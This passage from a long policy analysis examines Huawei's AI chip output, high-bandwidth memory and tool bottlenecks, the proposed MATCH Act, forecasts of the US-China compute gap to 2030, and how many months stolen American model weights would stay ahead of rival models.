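Losing EUV made Huawei's chips slower, but it hasn't been the bottleneck on how many Huawei can finish. Patel and colleagues conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories.

AI chips need only a small part of that capacity. A wafer has room for about 140 dies the size of the Ascend 950's, of which about 50 would work at the 35% yield above. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. At two dies per chip, that takes roughly 5,000 wafers a month, or 8% of SMIC's forecast advanced capacity for 2026. The estimate is rough, but the yield would have to be several times worse before the supply of dies became the main limit on AI chip production. Most of the remaining capacity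 can go to phone processors and other chips.

High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer. To make it, a factory drills vertical connections through memory dies, grinds the dies thin and stacks eight or more. One bad layer can ruin the stack, so even if each layer succeeds 95% of the time, only 66% of eight-layer stacks work. CXMT has plenty of capacity to make ordinary memory but has converted little of it to making stacks.

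Epoch AI divides Huawei's expected output for 2026 by the source of its memory:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary low-power memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stacks stockpiled by 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign stacks smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

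Half of the chips therefore have no high-bandwidth memory. This helps explain why Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026 exceeded what Patel and colleagues had forecast for the whole year. They had dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading language models, but Huawei found a use for it.

The 950PR mainly handles the first stage of inference, when the model reads the user's prompt and can process many words at once. It reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, about half as fast as a 910C or an H100. For the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, reading all the weights once would take 44 milliseconds, compared with 21 on an H100. A thief could use these chips to read long documents with a stolen model, but would want chips with faster memory to write the answers.

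About two thirds of the 750,000 chips with high-bandwidth memory use foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign stacks to run out in 2026, after which Huawei will depend on smuggling and two Chinese companies, CXMT and the smaller XMC.

### How quickly CXMT can fill the gap

CXMT was only beginning large-scale production of high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and its output at the start of the year was too small to supply hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Huawei scheduled the 950DT, the version that needs this memory, for the fourth quarter. Epoch AI thinks mass production of the 950DT probably began in the second half of the year, as CXMT's output grew. The smaller 950DT has 96 gigabytes of memory, which suggests that CXMT can make eight-layer stacks in volume but not yet twelve-layer ones.

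SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its monthly wafer starts for this memory from 30,000 at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. A control that froze them at the 2026 level would leave CXMT 45% below its expected capacity after one year and 70% below after two. These shortfalls are large for a tool control because CXMT is expanding quickly from a small base.

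The loss of AI computing power would still be modest at first. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory will add about one million H100-equivalents in 2028. Allowing for the five-month lag, a freeze at the end of 2026 would remove about half of that, or 500,000. The Institute for Progress forecast that China's total AI compute would be 8.8 million H100-equivalents a year earlier, so the loss would be less than 6% of the total. The loss could be much larger by 2030, when Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production.

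A freeze would also be hard to achieve. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT can still buy advanced equipment for the vertical connections from Japan and can use older stacking machines at lower speed. Epoch AI lists American etching machines for the vertical connections as controlled, but not those from Japan's Tokyo Electron. Matching controls on these machines and their parts would probably reduce China's AI chip output sooner than another lithography ban, since CXMT has enough ordinary memory wafers but is limited in its ability to convert them into stacked memory.

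### Huawei's plans to 2031

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips in each of the next two generations, with little help from better lithography:

| Year | Chip | Expected change |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | Two smaller dies from SMIC |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | Twice the performance on the same process |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | Twice the performance again, probably on a slightly denser process |
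| 2029 | Ascend 980 | Still no stacked logic dies |
| 2030 | Ascend 990 | First AI chip with stacked logic dies |

SMIC's next process should fit only about 20% more transistors into the same area. To make the Ascend 970 four times as fast as the 950, Huawei would need roughly three times as much silicon in each chip, unless it also improves the design. Dies could then become scarce again, particularly if Huawei makes many more chips. Epoch AI expects the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend chip to approach Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024.

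After that, Huawei's main hope is LogicFolding, its name for stacking one logic die on top of another. By 2031, Huawei aims to fit as many transistors into each square millimetre of a chip's footprint as a 1.4-nanometre process would. The first version, in a 2026 phone chip, raised transistor density by 54%. AI chips are harder to stack because their dies are larger and give off far more heat. In Epoch AI's example, half of the two-die stacks made from phone dies would work, compared with only about 1% of those made from 800-square-millimetre dies. These figures exclude any losses from bonding the dies together.

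Most of the machines for bonding dies are outside US export controls, and Chinese companies are buying them. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. A ban on these machines would not help against a model stolen in 2026, because the first AI chips to benefit from them are due in 2030.

### The size of the tool stockpile

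Chinese companies have bought several hundred ASML machines in recent years, and as many as 90 DUV machines may have arrived in a single year. Both figures are from a September 2026 analysis by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína több száz ASML-rendszert vásárolt az elmúlt években* (2026). At 90 machines a year, China's five domestic machines would replace less than a month of purchases.

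Only some of the imported machines can make advanced chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories bought dozens of ASML's high-end DUV machines over the past decade, and that their most advanced production lines now depend on them. The larger import total includes machines for older chips, though some of those machines could supply spare parts.

HardverFokusz.hu reports that China's share of ASML's revenue fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, and The Next Web reports that ASML expects about 20% in 2026. The decline is consistent with Chinese customers having stocked up ahead of restrictions, but tighter rules or higher sales elsewhere would also reduce China's share.

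In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributes an earlier surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands to a rush to buy ASML machines before export controls took effect. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new US tool controls six months late or never, which gave Chinese companies time to rush through orders for years' worth of equipment.

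Controls on named companies leave another gap. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, describes Chinese companies aggressively acquiring advanced DUV machines that the rules ban only for particular buyers. Huawei has built its own network of factories this way. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier.

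The three-year figure covers only lithography machines at two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, so it does not mean the whole industry has a three-year buffer. It also depends on the two companies' expansion plans. If they expanded at half the planned speed, the same machines would last six years. The figure also excludes spare parts, which matter more under a servicing ban.

### Cutting off parts and servicing

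Chipmaking machines need constant upkeep. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Under current Dutch rules, ASML can provide basic maintenance in China but can make only limited improvements to the machines.

ChinaTalk cites experts who suggest that, without this support, the affected machines would all stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself believes Chinese factories would not halt, because most of the engineers are Chinese and live in China, and the factories could hire them directly if ASML and Tokyo Electron left.

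Parts are the harder problem. The excimer laser that produces a DUV machine's light wears out and needs replacing. The usual suppliers are Cymer, an American company that ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might be able to provide a substitute, and unauthorised dealers already sell parts for many machines. Chinese etching and deposition machines are also close to good enough for advanced chips. No Chinese lithography machine is that close, and according to ChinaTalk, losing the ASML machines could stop China's advanced chipmaking for some years.

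In the best real test so far, the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA have had to stay out of China's advanced factories since October 2022. Three years later, SMIC was on course for 45,000 advanced wafers a month. An advanced factory can therefore keep running for years without some of its original suppliers.

This experience only partly shows what a full servicing ban would do, because Japanese and Dutch companies kept working in the same factories and American companies kept selling to less advanced factories nearby. Lam earned 43% of its revenue in China in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, so its parts were not hard to find there. Nobody has yet tested how long ASML's machines would run without the company's support.

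If the one-year estimate is right and output declines steadily, the last wafers would become chips up to five months after that year ends and enter service about six months later. The loss of Chinese chipmaking would therefore have its full effect on deployed compute 18 to 23 months after the ban. If the lithography machines failed suddenly, the factory would also lose most of its unfinished wafers, because each wafer returns to those machines dozens of times. Even then, finished chips would keep entering service for about six months.

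China could delay the effect further by reserving its working machines for AI chips. If 5,000 wafers a month are enough for Huawei's output, SMIC could lose more than 90% of its advanced capacity before a shortage of dies limited that output. Phone makers would suffer first. Engineers could also strip some machines for parts to keep others running. A servicing ban could work much faster than a ban on new machines, but a government that cared most about AI could protect AI chip production for longer than the fall in total output would suggest.

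### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would write tool controls into US law and extend them to servicing by foreign companies. It covers China's advanced factories and names companies including SMIC, CXMT and YMTC. If allies didn't adopt equivalent controls within 150 days, the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines.

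Members of Congress introduced the bill in April 2026. It originally included a nationwide ban on DUV exports to China, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawmakers soon narrowed the bill and dropped a nationwide ban on cryogenic etching machines, which companies including Lam and Tokyo Electron make, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 22 April, but neither chamber had held a full vote on the bill by 22 July (TrendForce, 2026).

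The act's supporters then looked for a faster way to pass it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report on Senator Jim Banks's website, said it would go into an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, and a Senate committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

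The Dutch government has campaigned against the US MATCH Act. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that ASML might be unable to do any business in China, as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. On 2 December, ahead of an important vote in Congress, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the restrictions "extremely unwise", according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). Two days later, when the act was still only a proposal, he announced a direct appeal to Congress.

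ChinaTalk compares the dispute with President Reagan's 1982 attempt to stop European companies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months. The Netherlands and Japan have already accepted some American authority over chip tools, so they may not tell their companies to ignore a servicing ban. But a ban that ended after a few months would do little damage, because a factory can postpone some maintenance and then catch up.

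The 150-day deadline would also give Chinese factories time to stock up on spare parts, as Chinese companies did with memory before the 2024 controls. If suppliers could meet the demand, five months of heavy buying might provide enough parts for a year or more. Even without those parts, the deadline would delay the full loss of Chinese-made chips in the one-year scenario above until about two years after the act became law.

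Passing the act now would leave a president with fewer new penalties to threaten if model weights were stolen later. The president could not threaten a servicing ban that was already in force, and might need Congress to lift it as part of a settlement.

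## Forecasts of the delay and of the compute gap to 2030

The most direct estimate of how long chip controls take to work comes from Erich Grunewald, who also co-wrote CNAS's estimate of chip smuggling. He gave it in 2025 on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, while commenting on a post called *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*. He separated the controls by what they restrict:

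| Control | Delay before it affects AI systems | Effect of a 2025 control begins |
|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1 to 2 years, or less for running models | 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory and chip design software | Probably in between | Between 2027 and 2030 |
| Chipmaking tools | About 5 years | Around 2030 |

For finished chips, Grunewald allowed 6 to 12 months to buy and install them and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. The total is 12 to 30 months, so "1 to 2 years" leaves out the slowest cases. A company that already has a model needs only the 6 to 12 months for buying and installing chips. The earlier worked example is similar, with no loss for six months and a 20% shortfall at month 12.

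He based his estimate for tools on the 2019 ban on EUV machines, which he thought was clearly limiting SMIC by 2023. He therefore expected tool controls imposed in 2025 to reduce chip production in the late 2020s and to affect AI models one or two years after that.

The memory rule of December 2024 offers a rough check on the middle row. China's stockpile of foreign memory lasted 13 to 20 months, and installing the finished chips takes about another six, so the rule would start to reduce deployed compute between July 2026 and February 2027. Grunewald's 6 to 18 months of development time would put the first weaker models between early 2027 and the summer of 2028, two to nearly four years after the rule. This is between his estimates for chips and tools, though all of his estimates are rough judgements with no detailed model behind them.

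### Whether 2030 is too late

The post that Grunewald answered argued that chip policy would come too late if powerful AI arrives soon. If it takes longer, the post argued, countries will gain more from using AI well than from controlling chip production, and chips would go wherever they earn the most. The post added that cheap power could make up for weaker hardware. Chips a quarter as efficient would still be worth using for inference in a country where energy costs less than a quarter as much.

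The point about energy is weak because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. An H100 in a server draws about 1.25 kilowatts, which costs 10 cents an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. That is about 5% of the $2.10 an hour it cost to rent an H100 in December 2025. Even free electricity couldn't make up for a chip that does a quarter of the work, unless the chip was also far cheaper, and cheap power doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips.

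In a note added to the post, its author accepted that Grunewald's points should materially change the post's conclusions and that export controls on chips probably would matter, though other policies on chip production still might not. The author also accepted the dates of 2027 and 2030.

Grunewald and the author still disagreed about whether a chip shortage beginning in 2030 would come soon enough to matter. Grunewald pointed out that even forecasters who predict rapid progress expect AI systems to outperform the best human programmers around 2029 or the early 2030s. The author replied that those forecasters expect the decisive events to be under way by then, so a shortage that only begins in 2030 would be irrelevant. Grunewald also thought that export controls could limit China's computing power well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

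This disagreement is about AI progress, so more data on chips won't settle it. The key issue is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Slow tool controls are nearly useless if it gives the leading country a permanent advantage before 2030, but losing compute in the 2030s would still hurt if its effects build up gradually. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, treats this as the fundamental question for US controls. They think AI systems able to build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close.

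### Two scenarios for American policy

Goujon and Reynolds compare two scenarios for American policy. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American computing power through the big US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its limits on remote access, stops much of the smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. They measure the gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by all the computing power available to Chinese companies.

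| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |
| China's loss under the strict policy | 42% | 71% | 40% |

The last row, calculated from Rhodium Group's figures, shows how much less compute China would have under the strict policy than under the transactional one, assuming the United States has the same amount under both. Goujon and Reynolds themselves say strict enforcement would double the 2027 gap, from 6 times to 12 times.

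If Chinese factories do well, strict controls would still leave China with 40% less compute in 2030 than it would otherwise have had, about the same loss as in 2027. The gap under strict controls would fall from 12 times to 5, but it would be only 3 times if the factories did equally well under the transactional policy.

The effect is most predictable in 2027, because China can't expand its chip production enough by then to replace much of what it loses. By 2030 the loss could be from 40% to 71%, depending mainly on how many chips China produces. A government that wants a dependable effect from controls on chips and rentals should therefore act early, and add tool and memory controls if it wants the effect to last.

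Acting early is also better if the controls are meant as a penalty. After several years of strict enforcement, nearly all of China's new chips would be domestic, and the United States would have few imports or rentals left to cut off. Its remaining options would mostly be controls on chipmaking tools and memory, which take effect more slowly.

The strong-growth case may overstate China's computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, so a US total of 200 million by 2030 is a fairly cautious guess. China would then need 40 million for the gap to be 5 times. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. Other Chinese chipmakers and earlier production would add to that, but 40 million still looks hard to reach.

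Goujon and Reynolds don't expect either scenario to happen in full. They think a muddle is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Such politics can lengthen the delay. For example, the Commerce Department reportedly held up for months a decision to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. It acted on 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with one of the firm's executives. Estimates that start from the date of a rule leave out this kind of delay.

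### A forecast of China's 2026 purchases

Grunewald also forecast how much computing power China would acquire in 2026, which is almost over. He expected the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300 chips, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, that is about 800,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million.

| Source | Forecast share | Forecast H100-equivalents | Estimate as of December 2026 |
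|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H200s | 60% | 480,000 | At most 110,000 to 165,000 |
| Huawei chips made in China | 25% | 200,000 | 535,000 to 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | 15% | 120,000 | Unclear, probably higher |

The H200 estimate is based on Nvidia's sales. The first shipments under the new licences made up less than 1% of $89 billion in quarterly sales, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the following quarter and then stopped. The two quarters total less than $3.3 billion, which would buy 110,000 to 165,000 H200s at an assumed price of $20,000 to $30,000 each. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet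 companies had received about 10,000 each, which suggests a similar or smaller total.

These sales are hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, which would be worth $12 billion to $18 billion at the same prices. Nvidia's distributors might own some of them, or buyers might have acquired them in other countries. The number could also be wrong, since it comes from two anonymous sources, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). These doubts make it risky to treat the Hong Kong chips as a reserve that would protect China for seven months.

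Huawei did much better than Grunewald expected. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the older 910C chips in that total may contain dies made in Taiwan, but the newer Ascend 950s alone account for about 535,000. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year.

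Smuggling probably exceeded the forecast too. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. If AI servers that reached China made up half of that value and cost as much as those in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 310,000 H100-equivalents.

The forecast total may therefore turn out roughly right, or somewhat low, even though the shares were badly wrong. Grunewald expected a memory shortage to hold Huawei back, but Huawei got around part of it by using ordinary memory. He also expected Chinese companies to receive the H200s that Washington had approved, but Beijing kept most of them out.

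The strength of a penalty that ends legal chip imports depends more on the share of new computing power they provide than on the total. If legal imports had provided 60% of new computing power, as forecast, ending them would have caused a 20% shortfall after a year in the worked example. They probably provided about 10%, so the shortfall would have been about 3%. A government that relied on the forecast would have expected a penalty about six times as strong as the one it got.

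### How much Huawei can make

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives two projections of Huawei's output. The high one is deliberately aggressive, and its figure for 2025 is double the highest public estimate at the time.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's chips, median projection | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
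| Huawei's chips, high projection | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia's chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high projection | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The aggressive projection for 2025 was therefore about right, and the estimate for 2026 falls halfway between the two projections for that year. But the main conclusion has held up so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, because Nvidia's newer chips are much faster.

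McGuire also projected that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Actual H200 deliveries were probably no more than a twentieth of that number.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) made a similar comparison before the H200 sales began. It estimated that the United States would have a 21- to 49-fold advantage in AI computing power made in 2026 if it exported no chips to China and nobody smuggled any. The advantage would shrink to between 1.2- and 6.7-fold if Nvidia could sell H200s without limit. The 21 and 49 figures cover the same chips, but the higher figure is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do much faster than 8-bit, a speedup that Chinese buyers of older chips can't get. IFP put Chinese output at 1% to 2% of American output in 2026, which now looks too low.

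Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 separates Huawei's lack of memory from the weakness of its chips. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia could therefore produce about 200 times as much computing power as Huawei if no foreign memory reached Huawei. By 2028, the memory gap narrows to 11 times but the arithmetic gap widens to 9 times, which leaves a computing power gap of about 100 times.

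More memory would therefore help Huawei but not let it catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it got from Chinese suppliers in 2028. Smuggling that much would cost more than $40 billion, which Epoch AI considers implausible.

The gap is smaller for running models. Measured by how fast the chips read memory, Huawei's output using Chinese high-bandwidth memory would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Huawei's 2028 chips alone would together read memory as fast as 2.8 million H100s, which is a lot for a country that mainly wants to run a model it already has.

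### Would tighter controls make China self-reliant sooner?

Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known critic of tighter controls. In April 2026 he told a podcaster that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In his written testimony to the Senate that December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he argued that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. But he also wants the United States to get the best chips first, and more of them than any other country.

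Critics like Huang argue that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers the customers that Nvidia loses. Sales to those customers pay for better designs and more factories, and the customers' engineers find and fix faults in the software. In their view, China needs few foreign chips after some years, so new controls can block little. The United States would have gained a larger lead for a few years but lost its future influence.

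Some recent evidence fits this. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Epoch AI thinks Chinese AI developers could help improve Huawei's software, as American developers helped improve Nvidia's. Telecom analyst Ma Jihua expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the switch to domestic chips, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

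Others think that controls will lose their effect for reasons mostly unrelated to Huawei. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smuggling undermines the controls and that developers such as DeepSeek respond to scarce hardware by making their algorithms more efficient. *Escape Velocity*, from the technology consultancy Futurum Group, adds that the controls don't reduce China's supply of AI researchers. The points about algorithms and researchers are true, but they don't show that chips have stopped mattering, because more efficient algorithms also help competitors with more chips, and researchers need computing power for their experiments.

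Supporters of controls reply that China was pursuing self-reliance anyway. It founded SMEE, a company meant to build Chinese lithography machines, about two decades before the October 2022 controls. In 2026 Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's H200s and Washington was willing to allow the sales, but Beijing kept most of the chips out. McGuire had said that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Beijing may have been holding out for something better than the H200, but a real preference for domestic chips now seems more likely.

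The controls may have helped create that preference, however. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Emerging Technology Observatory's study of the Chinese debate over the H200, found deep distrust of American policy. Many Chinese commentators worried that Washington could exploit China's reliance on the H200. If the controls did help create the preference, Huang's argument is stronger as a criticism of the original controls than as a reason to loosen them now, because a new licence wouldn't restore the lost trust.

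Supporters also say that tools and memory limit China's chip production more than a lack of customers does. The waiting lists for Chinese chips support this, since buyers already wait more than a year and another order would only lengthen the queue. The extra money could help Chinese toolmakers, but SMEE still had almost no market share in 2025 after more than 20 years of trying. Even in Tao's article, the telecom expert Xiang Ligang says the most advanced lithography machines are still a bottleneck.

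Goujon and Reynolds's scenarios help show how strong the self-reliance effect would have to be for strict controls to backfire. If US computing power in 2030 is set at 100, China has about 6 under the strict policy with weak chip production, 20 under the strict policy with strong production, and 20 under the transactional policy with weak production. Suppose Huang is completely right, and strict controls guarantee strong production while a transactional policy guarantees weak production. China would then have 20 under either policy, so strict controls would have gained the United States nothing by 2030, though they would still have left China with less compute in 2027. They would become a net loss only after 2030, if Chinese production kept growing faster as a result.

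If the effect were milder, strict controls would still be ahead in 2030 too. The self-reliance argument is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt the long-term value of permanent controls than to expect a new penalty to fail in its first two or three years.

### What would settle the argument

A good test would compare how fast Chinese chip production grows under tight and loose controls. The H200 licences could have provided one, but Beijing limited imports, so Chinese chipmakers never faced much competition from the H200.

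The rule of November 2026 is now the best test of Huang's case, because Epoch AI had already forecast that Huawei could make about one million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2028. If actual output is two or three times that, Huang's case becomes much stronger. If it is close to the forecast or lower, tools and memory probably matter more than the extra demand.

Output alone could mislead analysts, because CXMT might supply more memory than expected by buying or smuggling more foreign machines. They would also need to know how much of the equipment in new factories is Chinese, how many wafers an hour it processes and what share of the dies work. Chinese machines starting to replace ASML's on advanced production lines soon after a new control would be much better evidence of self-reliance than Huawei's revenue.

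Waiting times for Huawei's chips would also help, since extra customers could raise its output quickly only if it had unsold chips. Software problems are easier to check for, because developers often announce which chips they used. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run of its R2 model on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's. If several leading Chinese models were trained entirely on Huawei's chips, that would show that software was no longer an obstacle.

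### How far to trust the forecasts

The forecasts agree more closely than their evidence justifies, because they share so much of it. McGuire projected that Nvidia's best chip would be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027. David Feith, another supporter of the controls, repeats the figure, and Epoch AI puts the ratio at 17.5. All three numbers depend on what Nvidia and Huawei have said about their future products, so if Nvidia is late, all three will be wrong.

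Smuggling estimates also share sources. Epoch AI's estimate uses parts of the CNAS estimate that Grunewald co-wrote, and ChinaTalk uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output relies on SemiAnalysis for the number of memory wafers, so one mistake by SemiAnalysis about CXMT could appear in several forecasts that look independent.

Most of the forecasters also want a particular policy. McGuire argues in his subtitle that the controls should remain, the Institute for Progress (IFP) campaigned for tighter ones, and Huang wants to sell chips. This doesn't make their numbers wrong, and McGuire's high projection was a sensible way to test his own conclusion. But supporters of controls have tended to underestimate Huawei's output, and IFP's figure for 2026 was low, which helped its argument.

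Even the present gap is uncertain, and a forecast for 2030 can't be more precise than its starting point. American cloud companies have about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, according to King. If China has 1.8 million on its own soil and rents another 670,000, her low estimate, American companies have about 6.5 times as much computing power. If China rents 9 million, her high estimate, they have only 1.5 times as much. King favours the low estimate, which gives a gap close to the sixfold one that Goujon and Reynolds use.

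The forecasts are most useful for physical lead times, such as the months needed to install a chip or the years needed to bring a new production line to full output. They are much less reliable about how many chips China will get from each source, because that depends on political decisions. For example, Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in the current quarter. It sold China $2.4 billion of chips in that quarter, and then stopped shipping them.

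## How many months stolen model weights stay useful

The weights of a newly released American model would probably give a Chinese thief an advantage for about five to nine months. A thief who got the model before its release could have several months more, and one who took an older model would have less. These figures are inferred from how far other models trail the American ones, not from observing what a thief did with stolen weights.

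### When the window opens and closes

Stolen weights are useful from the time the thief gets the model running until the thief has built, or can download, a model that is just as good. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, while developers of closed models only let customers use the models remotely.

A stolen model stays useful even after the victim releases a better one. If an American company releases a stronger model a month after the theft, the stolen one may still be the best that the thief can run privately. The thief might rent the new model through an intermediary, but its developer could still read the requests, refuse some of them or close the account. The stolen copy would therefore remain more useful for anything secret or forbidden.

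The length of the window is a simple sum:

**useful window = months from release until a match − age of the model when stolen − months to get it running**

Suppose other models match a model seven months after its release. A thief who steals it two months after release and needs another month to get it running has a window of four months before other models catch up. If the theft happens three months before release instead, the model's age is −3 months and the window is nine months.

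### How far behind the other models are

Epoch AI scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Open-weight models have been closer than that in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best of them were an average of four months behind the best closed models in the first five months of the year. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

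Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

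The best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a longer gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

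### Turning a gap into a window

Most of these measurements show how much earlier an American model was as good as a given Chinese or open-weight model. How long stolen weights stay useful depends on how long another model will take to match the stolen American one. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these two gaps can differ, because the first depends on how fast the leader has been improving and the second on how fast the follower will improve.

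According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were four months behind closed models, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI also found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can both be right if closed models improved unusually fast in early 2026. If open-weight developers then improve at the usual pace, a stolen frontier model stays ahead of open-weight models for about seven months rather than four.

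In Mozilla's data, by contrast, open-weight models are catching up. Closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, but the maximum task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At these rates, open-weight models would reach the closed models' current level in about three months, while closed models take 4.4 months to improve by the same factor.

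A few windows can be calculated in hindsight. SemiAnalysis compared open-weight and closed models on a composite of four benchmarks. Open-weight models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, about 16 months after OpenAI released it. They took only about seven months to match GPT-4o, from May to December 2024.

In a more recent case, from Raschka's dates, Claude Fable 5 set a record on the index around 9 June 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had beaten it by 4 November. If somebody had stolen Fable 5 on its release day and used it immediately, its window of usefulness would have been at most 148 days, or just under five months.

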